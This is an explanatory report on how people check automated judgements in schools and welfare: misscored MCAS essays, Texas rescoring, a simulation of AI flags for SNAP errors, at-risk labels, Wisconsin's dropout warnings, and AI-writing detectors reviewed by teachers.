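Massachusetts gave wrong scores to about 1,400 of 750,000 essays in its 2025 state tests, the MCAS. According to Boston.com's *More than 1,000 MCAS essays scored incorrectly due to AI mishap*, the errors affected 145 districts. In mid-July, a teacher at an elementary school in Lowell noticed that some students' scores did not match their essays. Wendy Crocker-Roberge, the district's assistant superintendent, said that one essay was off by one point and another by two. She re-rated a third from 0 to 6 out of 7. The testing contractor, Cognia, investigated and had the affected essays rescored, and the state's education department attributed the errors to a temporary technical issue.

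The teacher found the fault during the period when districts can query preliminary results. The state also checks for discrepancies by having people score 10% of the essays after the engine does, a department spokesperson said. If those 75,000 essays were chosen at random, they would have included about 140 of the misscored ones.

Errors on 140 of 75,000 essays could easily go unnoticed in an average. If the engine and the human readers normally gave the same score to 60% of essays, disagreement on all 140 would lower that rate only to 59.9%. Quadratic weighted kappa gives more weight to large gaps, but it would also change little. If the average squared gap were normally 0.5, and pairing scores at random would raise it to 3, kappa would be 0.83. Misscoring all 140 essays by six points would lower it to about 0.81.

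Other uses of the same scores would be more likely to expose such a fault. A supervisor could look at every essay on which the engine's and the reader's scores differ by three points or more. The state could also calculate agreement separately for each batch. If all 1,400 errors fell in one batch of 5,000, agreement among the 500 essays that people read from that batch would drop from 60% to about 43%.

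It is not clear, however, that the 10% was random or that anyone compared the scores. DESE's *Scoring Student Answers to Constructed-Response Questions and Essays*, a web page from the Massachusetts education department, is consistent with the spokesperson's account. It describes a human "read-behind" score on 10% of essays in grades 3 to 8. But RIDE, whose students' essays were in the same pool, describes low-confidence routing, in which the engine's score stood for the 90% of essays on which it was most confident and expert readers set the final score for the other 10%. A footnote adds that this design yields no paired human and machine scores, so there would have been no agreement figure to monitor. The estimate of 140 essays would not apply either, because if a fault left the engine's confidence high, the affected essays would not have gone to human readers.

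Public accounts do not explain why these descriptions differ or why the check did not flag a problem. Under the routing RIDE described, if an essay's text field arrived empty, the system automatically recorded the answer as blank and sent it to nobody, so a fault could go unnoticed. That would explain a zero for a good essay, but not scores off by one or two points.

Tests before the scoring began could not have caught a temporary fault. The company that ran the engine had tested each scoring model against human scores on roughly 300 essays kept out of training, and every model it used passed. Even if the fault had existed by then, a set of that size would on average have contained fewer than one affected essay. The Massachusetts Board of Elementary and Secondary Education (2019) had also heard that automated scoring agreed very closely with expert scorers in an early pilot, but both results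 show how well an engine matches human scorers when it is working properly.

According to DESE, the engine and a person both score every grade 10 essay. This costs far more, but it provides two scores to compare, so a six-point gap would be visible for the individual student.

### Rescoring in Dallas

Texas districts can pay to have a person rescore a test. The Dallas Morning News' *Dallas ISD asked for rescore of thousands of STAAR tests* (2025) reported that Dallas submitted 5,420 tests that year, and that scores rose on 35% of them. The year before, scores rose on about 43% of more than 4,600 tests.

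Dallas chose which tests to send, and it had a financial reason to choose those whose scores were most likely to rise, because the state charges $50 for every test whose score stays the same. Government Technology reported that the district limited the number of tests it sent because of this fee, which would have come to about $176,000 for the unchanged tests in 2025. The results therefore don't show that a third of all Dallas scores were too low.

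By the end of July, districts statewide had sent in roughly 21,600 of more than 3 million reading tests for rescoring, and nearly 6,200 scores had changed. That is 28% of the rescored tests but only 0.2% of all tests. District leaders point to the high share of rescored tests whose scores rose, while state officials stress how few tests were affected. Neither percentage is an error rate, because the larger one covers only tests that someone suspected, and the smaller one is calculated as if every test that wasn't sent in had been scored correctly.

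The Texas rules also allow a score to rise but not to fall. Suppose an engine is neither harsh nor generous, and a second reader agrees with it on 60% of tests, gives a higher score on 20% and a lower score on 20%. Under these rules, 20% of the scores would rise and none would fall, so the engine would look too harsh.

State officials also say that people originally scored some of the tests sent in for rescoring, so the engine is not responsible for every change. In July 2025, a Texas court ruled against districts that had challenged automated scoring. Chief Justice Scott Brister wrote in the ruling that rescoring can show whether the engine and a human grader agreed, "but not necessarily which one was 'right.'"

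A chosen sample can still correct individual scores and reveal that a problem exists. At one Dallas high school, scores rose on 22 of 59 rescored tests, and seven students went from failing to passing. The third-grade results are harder to explain by selection or ordinary disagreement between readers. Of the roughly 450 third-grade tests that Dallas sent in, 85% received higher scores, and nearly 40% gained at least 4 points on a 10-point scale. Careful readers seldom differ by that much, so many of the original scores were probably badly wrong. Some may have been the automatic zeros that the state's random draw leaves out. But because these tests were hand-picked, they cannot show how many other third-graders received scores that were just as wrong.

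### Checking only flags, or other cases too: a simulation

In US food assistance, states draw a random sample each month from all households in the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), including those that nobody suspected. Auditors re-examine the files, interview the households again and gather new information to establish what each should have received. This is a much stronger reference standard than a quick second reading, and it shows the total amount of error.

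*Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (Chohlas-Wood, 2026) uses these audits to simulate different ways of reviewing cases before payment. A hypothetical AI tool flags possible mistakes in caseworkers' payment calculations for a reviewer to check. From October 2027, states with payment error rates of 6% or more will have to pay part of the cost of SNAP benefits. In the paper's data, 27 jurisdictions (26 states and the District of Columbia) start at or above that level.

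Chohlas-Wood simulated all the results and did not test such a tool. He assumed that the AI would flag 80% of the errors visible in a case file, that 80% of its flags would be right, and that reviewers would correct 80% of the real errors it flagged. He also assumed that the AI could not flag errors caused by missing information, such as income from a job the household never mentioned. In the simulation, an ordinary review, in which a person checks part of a case without a flag, took twice as long as checking a flag and had a 50% chance of correcting the errors in that part.

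The table shows how many of the 27 jurisdictions each approach brought below 6%. In the combined approach, reviewers check all the flags and then do ordinary reviews of cases without flags.

| Assumptions | Flags alone | Flags plus ordinary review |
|---|---|---|
| Main assumptions | 19 | 26 |
| AI flags 60% of the errors it can detect | 17 | 25 |
| AI flags 100% of the errors it can detect | 21 | 27 |
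| Reviewers correct 60% of flagged errors | 17 | 24 |
| Reviewers correct 100% of flagged errors | 21 | 27 |
| AI can detect fewer kinds of error | 14 | 25 |
| AI can also detect unreported information | 27 | 27 |

Under the main assumptions, adding ordinary review brings seven more jurisdictions below the threshold. Making the AI or its reviewers perfect helps much less, because many of the remaining errors can't be seen in the file and are never flagged. Flags alone did as well as the combined approach only when Chohlas-Wood let the AI see information that households had not reported. Real applications rarely contain that information, just as a school's records didn't include the student's operation.

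Flags still made review much cheaper in the simulation. Ordinary review in order of risk, without AI flags, brought 25 jurisdictions below the threshold but cost about seven times as much at the median as the combined approach. These figures are somewhat optimistic because Chohlas-Wood picked the best set of checks for each budget in hindsight, and his data leave out households that should have received nothing.

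The combined approach left only the District of Columbia above 6%. The District needed to remove about 57% of its payment errors by value, but the approach removed 55%. One reason is that reviewers checked only the flagged part of each case they opened. When Chohlas-Wood had them search the unflagged parts of those cases as well, all 27 jurisdictions fell below the threshold, though usually at a higher cost.

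## How do teachers use engagement data to challenge a label?

A teacher who doubts an "at risk" label often starts with the student's engagement data, such as attendance, logins, clicks, time on task and submissions. This data can show that the label is based on a mistake. But many systems produce the label from the same data, so whatever made the label wrong can also mislead the teacher.

### What each record measures

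Each record counts something that only partly corresponds to engagement.

| Record | What it counts | Too low if the student... | Too high if the student... |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attendance | Days or lessons for which someone marked her present | was on a school trip that the office coded as an absence | sits in class and does no work |
| Logins | Times that someone opened her account | stays logged in for days | lets her brother use the account |
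| Clicks | Pages or items opened | downloads a whole unit at once | keeps hunting for a page she can't find |
| Time on task | Minutes of recorded activity | works on paper | leaves a page open and walks away |
| Submissions | Work that reached the platform, often by a deadline | hands in a paper copy | uploads an empty or copied file |

Several of these errors tend to occur together. If a student's laptop breaks, her logins, clicks and time on task will all fall and her submissions will probably be late, so four poor figures may have a single cause. A shared device can make figures too high as well as too low, because when two brothers work under one account, the platform records all their activity for one of them and none for the other.

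Even a week with no recorded practice is ambiguous. *From Heuristics to Analytics* (Qiu, Thomas and colleagues, 2026) notes that the student may have disengaged or may simply have been absent. The paper examined the records of 425 middle-school students who used mathematics tutoring software between 2010 and 2012. Of these students, 98% had at least one gap in their practice, and the average student had four. Because gaps were so common, one empty week is weak evidence that a particular student has disengaged. Long practice time can also be a bad sign, since some students spend a long time on a problem without mastering it, which researchers call "wheel-spinning".

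Teachers also tend to mean more by engagement than a platform can count. Hagood (2021), in *How University Instructors See Student Engagement and Risk Status*, interviewed and surveyed 21 professors at a North American university that used the learning platform Canvas. The professors associated engagement with deeper thinking about course content as well as familiar kinds of class participation. Canvas showed them activity logs, submitted work and a gradebook. Some thought it captured engagement, while others thought it did so only partly or not at all. Most found it of limited use and relied on personal contact with students instead.

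The sample was small, and the professors' preference for personal contact doesn't show that such contact made their judgements more accurate. Students who have disengaged are probably not the ones who talk to a professor most, so the platform's records may be the only early sign that they are in trouble.

### The steps of a challenge

A teacher can challenge an at-risk label in four steps:

1. Check that the record is correct and current.
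2. Look for another explanation of the figures, such as illness, offline work or a shared device.
3. Add what the model never saw, such as a recent test or a conversation with the student.
4. Confirm or change the label, and write down why.

Checking the record first makes sense because it takes little judgement, and because an error in one student's file may also affect other students.

The invented case of the student who had the operation is an example. On day 90 of the school year, the model gives her a score of 0.62, above the threshold of 0.50. Her file shows 17 absences, three weeks without a login and four missing assignments.

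The teacher compares the file with the class register. Two of the 17 absences were days on a school trip, which the office had coded wrongly. The assignment data are two weeks old, and the student has since handed in two of the four missing assignments. The school corrects the file and runs the model again. Her score falls to 0.55, so the label stays.

The remaining 15 absences are consecutive, and a hospital letter covers them all. The three weeks without logins fall in the same period. For part of that time the student worked at home on paper worksheets, which the platform couldn't record. The teacher now knows why the figures are low, but she doesn't yet know whether the student is at risk, because the student still missed three weeks of teaching.

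The most important evidence comes from the five weeks since the student returned. She scored 71% and 76% on two tests, compared with an average of 74% before the operation. The model had only the marks from her last report, which came out before these tests. Her mathematics teacher agrees that she has caught up, and she has a date for handing in the last two assignments.

The teacher changes the label to "not at risk". In her note, she lists the corrected absences and the test results, and sets a date to review the label again after the next report. If the student had scored 45% and 50% on the tests, she would have followed the same steps and confirmed the original label, even though the operation explained every absence.

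The note shows whether an override corrected a bad record or relied on new information, which a count of overrides cannot show. If several notes mention school trips, the office has a coding fault to fix. The school can also check the notes later, once it knows which students passed.

The same steps apply to a student the model did not flag, but only if someone opens his file. A boy whose sister uses his account may look active when he has stopped working.

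### Evidence the model has already used

If the teacher had looked only at the absences, she would have learned little that the model didn't already have. Suppose the model's scores are well calibrated, so about 55% of students who score 0.55 are at risk. The student's absences already contributed to that score, so a teacher who sees the score and then becomes more certain because of the absences has counted them twice.

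The size of this mistake can be calculated with odds, which are the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it is not. New evidence changes the odds as follows:

new odds = old odds × (how common the evidence is among at-risk students / how common it is among other students)

Both groups in the bracket must be students with records like hers, because the score already reflects those records. A score of 0.55 gives odds of 0.55/0.45, or about 1.22. Suppose among students with such records, 20% of those at risk would do as well on the two tests as she did, and 80% of the others would. The ratio is 0.25, so the odds fall to 0.31, a probability of about 23%.

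Suppose that, across all students, long absences are three times as common among those at risk as among the rest. A teacher who multiplied the odds by three would get 3.67 and conclude that the student had a 79% chance of being at risk. The correct ratio is 1, because the model already used the absences to calculate the flag, so the probability stays at 55%. Few teachers will do this calculation, but they can easily make the same error by eye when a dashboard shows a flag next to the figures behind it, because the figures appear to confirm the flag.

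Data that the model used can still expose a mistake in several situations:

- The record was wrong or out of date, as with the school trip.
- The model used a total, and the detail behind it tells a different story. If the model received only the number of absences, the fact that 15 of them fell in one block is new information.
- A value was missing and the developers filled the gap. Jimenez Martinez, Sood and Mahto (2024), in *Early Detection of At-Risk Students Using Machine Learning*, did this with single imputation, which replaces each missing value with one estimate. A teacher who knows the true value can correct the estimate.
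- The combination of figures is unusual. A student with no logins and perfect submissions may resemble nobody in the records from which the model learned.

To tell these situations apart, the teacher needs to know which records the model used, in what form and from what date. Platform logs and draft histories also serve as evidence in misconduct cases, where the dispute is usually about who did the work.

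### Instructions for school teams

Guidance for schools covers much of this process, although it doesn't describe it as a challenge. Marken, Scala and colleagues (2020), in *Early Warning Intervention and Monitoring System Implementation Guide*, set out a procedure for the American Institutes for Research (AIR), a US research organisation. It has seven steps:

1. Form a team and divide up the roles.
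2. Set up the data tool and keep its contents current.
3. Review the data to see who has a flag and for what.
4. Interpret the data by looking for underlying causes.
5. Match students with suitable help.
6. Monitor the students and the help they receive.
7. Evaluate the process and improve it.

The team meets at least once a month and repeats steps 3 to 6 throughout the year. One person is responsible for keeping the data accurate, and checks attendance monthly and marks after each grading period. In step 4, the team gathers evidence from outside the tool. Marken and colleagues suggest samples of the student's work, classroom observations, marks from earlier years, and conversations with the student, her family and her teachers. They also advise the team not to consider a disagreement settled until all its members, and others affected by the decision, understand the reasoning.

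These instructions cover checking records and looking for explanations and new evidence, but the team doesn't decide whether the flag was right in any of the seven steps. It looks for the cause of the flag and then for help that fits the cause. To measure the precision of its flags, a school would have to add that decision and count the results.

The way these flags arise helps explain the omission. Many schools start with simple thresholds, such as missing 10% of instructional time, failing a course or having a grade average of 2.0 or lower on a 4-point scale. A newer edition for high schools, *High School Early Warning Intervention and Monitoring System Implementation Guide* (Scala, Husby-Slater and colleagues, 2023), gives the example of a student who is flagged when she misses her tenth day on the 98th day of school, because she has then missed 10.2% of school days so far. If one of those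 absences were a clerical error, the figure would be 9.2% and the flag would disappear. If the register is correct, the flag is accurate about her attendance, but it doesn't establish that she is likely to miss graduation. The link between attendance and graduation also varies by place. Scala and colleagues cite a study of three Ohio districts in which the most accurate thresholds differed from one district to another.

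They also treat a flag as a sign that the school is not meeting the student's needs. On that view, the operation would not cancel the flag, but the school would respond with help on the missed lessons instead of a talk about attendance. This protects students who have a good excuse for their absences but still need help. It is less useful for deciding how to respond to a student who needs no help.

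An example in the 2020 guide shows why teams should compare flags before they respond to students one by one. A high school noticed that more first-year students were failing biology, regardless of teacher. The biology teachers had not changed the curriculum or their grading. The team found that the school had reordered its science courses, so students were starting biology without some of the content they needed. The teachers added that content, and a year later far fewer students failed. Checking each student's engagement data would probably not have revealed the cause, and the team might have assigned tutoring to a new group every year.

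A teacher working alone would have had trouble seeing this pattern because, under the guide's privacy rules, teachers see data only for students in their own classes. The team and the school's administrators see data for all students, so a teacher who finds an error in one file needs to report it to one of them, who can check other files for the same error.

A randomised trial in 73 high schools tested the AIR procedure in 2014–15. Scala and colleagues report that after one year, schools that used it had smaller shares of students who were chronically absent or had failed a course. Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023), in *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*, describe the effect on absence as small and note that the trial found no effect on suspensions or low grade averages. The trial compared schools using the whole procedure with schools using none of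 it, so it cannot show whether teams recognised wrong flags.

### Studies in which staff saw the predictions

In the 2024 study by Jimenez Martinez and colleagues, university teachers received a model's predictions during the term. The researchers had fitted their models to autumn 2023 data on 119 students at California State University, Fullerton. They counted 21 of these students as at risk because each had a grade of D or lower and had repeated the course. The ten inputs most closely related to this outcome included page views on Canvas, the number of interactive activities such as discussion posts, and the share of assignments handed in on time. They also included the student's current course score, which largely determines the grade that defines the label, so high accuracy on the autumn data is less impressive than it looks.

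The spring test was harder, because the model had only engagement and demographic data. Participating faculty received a list of predictions for all their students and a separate list of those at risk. When the final grades came out, the researchers found that 10% of the predictions had been wrong.

That figure combines false positives and false negatives. If about 18% of students were at risk in spring, as in autumn, the model did better than one that flagged nobody, but it could still have missed more than half of the at-risk students. Faculty may also have helped students on the lists, which would have changed some outcomes. The paper doesn't report what faculty did with the lists or whether they disputed any labels, so it provides no evidence of how well they checked the model.

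Qiu and colleagues studied how staff reason about predictions, using models that forecast how many minutes a student would practise in the following week and how many new skills she would master. Students practised for about 43 minutes a week, and the best model's forecast of that time was off by about 8 minutes on average, compared with 10.4 for simple rules such as repeating last week's figure. A model that used only recent activity forecast practice time almost as well as one with all the inputs, so a tutor who checked such a forecast against the student's recent activity would mostly be looking at the same evidence the model had used.

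The researchers then interviewed eight college students who worked part-time as online mathematics tutors. Each tutor set goals for students in four prepared scenarios. In some scenarios, the recommended goal was counterintuitive, such as a lower target for a student who had just exceeded hers. Depending on the version, the dashboard gave no recommendation, a recommended number, or a number with an explanation that cited the student's data. The version with the explanation influenced all eight tutors most. They trusted reasons based on several weeks of history but doubted claims about a student's ability or the difficulty of her work unless the terms were clear. They generally wanted to keep the final decision.

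The tutors found the explanations persuasive, but the researchers did not test whether the explanations led to better decisions. An explanation built from real data could make a tutor more willing to accept a bad recommendation as well as a good one. The tutors were setting practice goals, which has lower stakes than disputing an at-risk label.

Neither study measured whether access to engagement data raises the catch rate, and Hagood's interviews with professors could not measure it. An experiment could measure this using past cases with known outcomes, including some that were wrongly labelled. One group of teachers would see only the labels, and another would also see the engagement data. The researchers would have to compare wrongful override rates as well as catch rates, since more data also gives teachers more reasons to overturn a correct label.

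### Wisconsin's dropout warnings

Records from Wisconsin's statewide Dropout Early Warning System (DEWS) show what staff need to know before they can challenge a label. The state's education department launched DEWS in 2012 and ran it for about a decade. It scored each student from 0 to 100 on their chance of graduating within four years of starting high school. According to Perdomo and colleagues, counsellors mainly used it to decide which incoming ninth-graders to look at first.

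The inputs came from the previous school year. The Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction's *WISEdash for Districts Dropout Early Warning System (DEWS) Dashboards* page lists attendance, days of suspension or expulsion, changes of school, and state test results in English and mathematics. The model also used the student's school and demographic characteristics. Perdomo and colleagues count more than 40 inputs, including race, gender and family income. The AIR guides, by contrast, tell schools to flag students only for things that can change. A teacher could get a wrong absence corrected, but if a student's race or former school had lowered her score, the teacher had no error to correct.

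The data were a year old, so attendance in the current year was evidence the model had not used. The department encouraged schools to combine the score with more recent local information. The 2020–21 scores for eighth-graders relied on even older test results, from sixth grade, because Wisconsin held no state tests in spring 2020. Students without enough data got no score, and the department warned schools not to read a missing score as a sign of low risk.

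A student was labeled high-risk if her score plus the margin of error was below 78.5, low-risk if her score minus the margin was above 78.5, and moderate-risk otherwise. With a typical margin of about 3 points, a student who scored 75 was high-risk and one who scored 76 was moderate-risk. A teacher who saw only the label could not tell how close the student was to the cutoff.

Perdomo and colleagues compared the risk scores of about 215,000 eighth-graders with their later graduation records. About 97% of low-risk students graduated on time, as did 83% of moderate-risk students and just under 70% of high-risk students. As a predictor of failing to graduate on time, the high-risk label therefore had a precision of a little over 30%. Some high-risk students may have graduated because their school acted on the label. Each year, about 11% of students were labeled high-risk and 6% moderate-risk,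 which implies that the high-risk label covered roughly half of those who failed to graduate on time.

The scores also underestimated students' chances of graduating on time. The department told schools that a score of 60 meant that 60% of similar students had graduated on time. In fact, about 80% of non-White students with scores of about 60 did so, as did about 80% of White students with scores of only about 35. White students were therefore more likely to graduate than non-White students with the same score, and a high-risk label was more likely to be a false alarm for them. If schools had given out help strictly in order of score, they would have put White students ahead of non-White students who were just as likely to drop out. Perdomo and colleagues found a similar pattern for students with disabilities and for those who qualified for free or reduced-price school lunches, who would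 also have been ranked too low for help.

These results do not show which students bore more of the false alarms, because that also depends on how many students in each group got the label. Take two invented groups of 1,000 students:

| | Labelled high-risk | Of these, graduated | All graduates | Share of labels that were wrong | Share of graduates wrongly labelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 50 | 40 | 950 | 80% | 4% |
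| Group B | 300 | 180 | 800 | 60% | 23% |

Labels are wrong more often in Group A, but students who will graduate are far more likely to be wrongly labelled in Group B. A teacher reviewing one label needs to know how often labels like it are wrong. A school checking whether the system burdens one group more than another also needs the last column.

To test whether the labels affected graduation, Perdomo and colleagues compared students who scored within one point above a cutoff with those who scored within one point below it. These students are nearly alike except for the label, so a jump in graduation at the cutoff would suggest that the label had an effect. Near the upper cutoff, a moderate-risk label instead of a low-risk one raised on-time graduation by an estimated 2.2 percentage points (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.1). A high-risk label instead of a moderate-risk one raised it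 by an estimated 4.8 points (−2.0 to 11.6). Both intervals include zero, so the labels may have helped considerably or not at all. The comparison also doesn't measure the effect on students far from the cutoffs, including those at greatest risk.

The effect is uncertain, possibly because schools lacked the guidance and money to turn a label into useful help. Perdomo and colleagues also question whether individual scores were necessary. They found that school and district characteristics, such as size, budget and student make-up, identified students who needed help about as well as the full model did. Five schools accounted for 10% of the state's dropouts. Within a school, the individual data available to the researchers were only weakly related to who graduated, so a counsellor reviewing the same data would have learned little. Her knowledge of the student from other sources may have been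 more useful, although the researchers didn't test this. They warn against applying their findings to places with very different social patterns, such as New York City.

Counsellors also had little chance to learn from their decisions. According to the Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction's *Dropout Early Warning System (DEWS)* summary, about 6,000 students dropped out of the state's public schools each year, most of them in 11th or 12th grade. A counsellor who changed a ninth-grader's label would therefore usually have waited two years or more to find out whether she was right.

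The Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction has since paused DEWS. It told district administrators in a letter that schools would lose access to the data from 12 October 2023 while it looked into tools that would better meet the current needs of staff and students. It also told districts to keep using their local data to prevent dropouts. The notice was still on the department's website in August 2026.

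## Can teachers check a flag for cheating or AI-written work?

Teachers can rarely check whether a flag for cheating or AI-written work is correct. They can check an essay score by marking the essay again, and an "at risk" label by waiting to see how the year ends, but they rarely have anything similar to check these flags against. As a result, they seldom find out whether their past judgements were right, and a teacher who wrongly confirms a flag accuses an honest student of cheating.

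### How many flags are right?

Suppose students hand in 1,000 essays, and a language model wrote 50 of them. A detector catches 90% of the AI-written essays and wrongly flags 2% of the others. It flags 45 AI-written essays and 19 of the 950 that students wrote themselves. About 70% of its flags are right, not 98% as someone might assume from the 2% false positive rate.

Precision depends heavily on how common AI-written work is, which schools usually don't know.

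| AI-written essays per 1,000 | Right flags | Wrong flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 20 | 31% |
| 50 | 45 | 19 | 70% |
| 200 | 180 | 16 | 92% |

Small error rates also add up. If a detector wrongly flags about 2% of honest essays at random, an honest student who writes ten essays a year has an 18% chance of at least one wrong flag. If the detector instead reacts to a certain style of writing, it will repeatedly flag the same few students, and a teacher may take the repeated flags as confirmation that they cheated.

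The best current detectors seem to do much better than this invented one. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) tested detectors on about 36,000 documents from 24 public collections, including student essays. The commercial detector Pangram 4.1 caught 97% of the fully AI-written texts and flagged none of 9,687 human-written English texts. Google's general-purpose model Gemini 4 Carbon caught the same share and wrongly flagged one text. At those rates, the 1,000 essays would produce about 48 correct flags and probably no wrong ones. However, one of the paper's authors works for Pangram's maker, and results on public collections may not apply to a particular school's students.

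These figures also compare text that a person wrote alone with text that a model wrote alone, but much student work mixes the two. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) contrasts a student who uses a language model to refine the wording of her own claims with one who has it write the full draft. A single detection score doesn't distinguish between them, even if the school allows the first use and forbids the second. *Limits of LLM Text Detectors in Education* (2025) found that even minor AI improvements to human-written text raised the false positive rate, and that detectors did worse on short texts.

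Cheng, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Ability of AI detection tools and humans to accurately identify different forms*, tested how AI editing affects the scores of three free detectors. They had GPT-4o edit the introductions of 30 journal articles from before ChatGPT. ZeroGPT rated the originals 6.5% AI-written on average. That rose to 20% after GPT-4o checked only spelling and punctuation, and to 43% after heavier editing. Grammarly's detector rated the same edited texts only 3% and 11.5%, but it rated fully AI-written introductions only 50%.

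Suppose 200 of the 950 honest students used permitted polishing, and an excellent detector flags one in five of them. That adds 40 wrong flags to its 48 right ones, for a precision of 55%. Someone who bans all AI editing would call most of those 40 flags correct. Desai and colleagues had the same problem. Their collections count any human text that has passed through a language model as AI prose, even if the model changed only about 2% of the words, while Pangram's label requires more editing than that. They therefore didn't score Pangram on such texts.

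The software company Turnitin does not report AI writing below 20%, and says it tests its detector to keep false positives under 1%. Its vice-president of AI, Josh Johnston, said in a statement printed in Times Higher Education's *‘Inconsistent’ AI detection ‘should prompt assessment rethink’* that a detection should open a conversation between teacher and student. The teacher still has to judge who wrote the essay.

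### Can people recognise AI-written text?

Some people can recognize AI-written text. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, hired nine native English speakers to read 60 nonfiction articles of under 1,000 words. Half came from American newspapers and magazines, and GPT-4o wrote the other half to the same headlines. The four readers who did not use language models for writing caught 57% of the AI-written articles but also wrongly flagged about 52% of the human ones, so they were close to guessing. The other five, who often used language models for writing, caught 93% and wrongly flagged 3% to 4%, without any training or feedback.

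Those five then read four more batches, some written by newer models or altered to evade detection. Their majority vote was wrong on one of 300 articles. Individually they were less reliable. One caught only five of 30 articles by OpenAI's o1-pro, and another wrongly flagged 30% of the human articles in one batch. A school that sends each flag to a single experienced teacher would get an individual's error rate, not that of a majority vote.

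The experienced readers looked for particular words that models overuse, formulaic structure and vaguely optimistic endings. The other readers took any fancy word or neutral tone as a sign of AI. They also expected people to write more grammatically than machines, but people make more errors. Teachers with such beliefs could wrongly suspect students who write formally.

In most studies, teachers have trouble telling AI-written work from students' own. In the two experiments of *Do teachers spot AI?*, 89 novice and 200 experienced teachers could not identify ChatGPT's texts among student essays, and both groups were overconfident. According to *From Superficial Outputs to Superficial Learning* (2025), the experienced teachers did somewhat better with good texts but often mistook weak AI-written ones for students' work. A student who asks AI for a mediocre essay may therefore be harder to catch.

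Other teachers did a little better than chance. UC San Diego's *ChatGPT Tricks Teachers* describes a test at a high school in which teachers saw pairs of essays, one by a student and one by ChatGPT, and were right about 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The task was easier than checking a flag because the teachers knew that one essay in each pair was AI-written. In *Can educators distinguish between medical student and generative AI‐authored reflections?*, 28 medical educators correctly classified an average of 2.7 out of four texts, compared with two for guessing.

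Most readers seem unable to make finer distinctions. Cheng and colleagues asked five health-education specialists, all co-authors of the paper, to sort the introductions into five degrees of AI use. They were right 19% of the time, compared with 20% expected from guessing. Of 30 introductions that people had written alone, they called five fully human, 13 fully AI-written and 12 a mixture. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026), a systematic review, lists other small studies with results near chance, including one that tested seven university instructors.

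Markers who aren't looking for AI-written work notice even less. The Star's *Study* (2024) reports an experiment at a British university in which researchers mixed ChatGPT's answers with real psychology exam scripts, and markers missed 94% of the ChatGPT answers. Suspicion doesn't always lead to a report. EdTech Chronicle describes a study in Vietnam in which Turnitin identified 91% of papers as containing AI-generated text, while faculty formally reported 54.5% as possible misconduct.

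It is hard to say how much experience explains the gap between Russell and colleagues' best readers and everyone else, because the studies also differ in text type, language and model, as *Learning to detect AI texts and learning the limits* points out. Russell and colleagues also used professional journalism rather than student writing, and their AI text came from GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-pro, so the results do not show how well people recognise text from the models of 2026. In Desai and colleagues' tests, models' accuracy at judging who wrote the prose rose from 55% for GPT-4o to 94% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, so a teacher in 2026 may well be checking a tool that judges authorship better than she does.

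Russell and colleagues' error rates show what review might do to the 64 flags in the first example.

| Reviewer | Right flags upheld | Wrong flags upheld | Precision afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 45 | 19 | 70% |
| Reader without experience | 26 | 10 | 72% |
| Frequent user of language models | 42 | 1 | 98% |

The inexperienced reader dismisses 19 correct flags, still accuses ten honest students and barely improves precision. The calculation assumes that the reader's mistakes are unrelated to the detector's and that the flag doesn't influence the reader.

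### How a detector's report changes the reading

An experiment with 214 university teachers suggests that teachers may not be able to ignore a flag. Du, Liu and Xian (2026), in *Automation bias in teachers’ evaluation of student writing*, gave them all the same Chinese course paper, preceded by an invented detection report. The report put the AI content at either 7% or 87%. For half of the teachers in each group, it also highlighted four rather formulaic sentences in red and suggested reviewing them.

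| | 7%, no highlighting | 7%, highlighting | 87%, no highlighting | 87%, highlighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mark out of 100 | 73.3 | 71.9 | 60.6 | 51.6 |
| Logical structure, out of 7 | 4.5 | 4.4 | 3.5 | 2.9 |

Teachers can reasonably be more suspicious of a paper after a reliable detector gives it a high score. But the quality of an argument doesn't depend on who wrote it, so the lower marks for logic suggest that the report affected how teachers judged the whole paper. Teachers who saw the 87% score were also more willing to demand revisions or ask the student to explain how he wrote the paper.

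The experiment used a single paper and two extreme percentages, and only 16 of the teachers had ever used a detector. It also couldn't measure a catch rate, because the researchers had constructed the paper and no student's authorship was in question. A teacher can easily take the precaution of marking the paper and noting any doubts before she opens the detector's report, much as scorers in Texas don't see the engine's score. Du and colleagues did not test this precaution.

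A detector is easier to check if it gives reasons and the teacher judges those as well as the percentage. Desai and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5.5 sometimes argued that a text must be human because it contained a date from before language models existed. On texts in which a model had written up or polished a person's ideas, its accuracy fell from 80% to 35% when it used this argument. A teacher could reject that reason at once, since a language model can write any date.

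### Drafts, keystrokes and logs

Evidence of how a student produced the work is usually more useful than rereading the finished text, because the detector hasn't used that evidence. A draft history stores earlier versions of a document and the time each was saved. A keystroke record shows each key press, deletion and paste. A platform log lists the pages that a student's account or device requested.

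| Record | Supports the student if... | Raises doubt if... | But perhaps the student... |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft history | the text grew over several sessions, with false starts | whole finished paragraphs appeared at once | wrote them in another program |
| Keystroke record | she paused, deleted and rephrased as she wrote | she typed steadily from start to finish with few corrections | was copying out her handwritten draft |
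| Platform log | she opened the readings before she cited them | her account requested course pages during a closed-book exam | had left the pages open on another device |

Suppose a detector flags a student's history essay, and the draft record shows that 1,100 of its 1,400 words were pasted in at once. He could have copied them from a chatbot or from his own notes. If he says he wrote the essay in a notes app and can show the teacher versions from four different days that lead up to the pasted text, those versions explain the paste and support his account. If he has no such file, the paste remains unexplained, but the teacher still can't tell from it where the words came from.

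Draft histories can also make a cheating student look honest, for example if she slowly retypes a chatbot's essay and rewords it along the way. They don't show where ideas came from, so a student can write up a chatbot's ideas in her own words without the history revealing it. Asking her to explain her argument tests her understanding more directly, though an honest student may do badly because she is nervous.

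### The Dartmouth logs

In 2021, Dartmouth's medical school in the United States treated platform logs as evidence of misconduct, and it later dropped every charge. The New York Times' *Online Cheating Charges Upend Dartmouth Medical School* (2021) describes how the case began. Students took closed-book exams remotely on a locked-down laptop or tablet and had to keep a backup device nearby. After a professor reported possible cheating, technology staff searched records from the learning platform Canvas covering more than 3,000 exams. They looked for activity on a course's home page during an exam, followed by activity on a study page related to a question.

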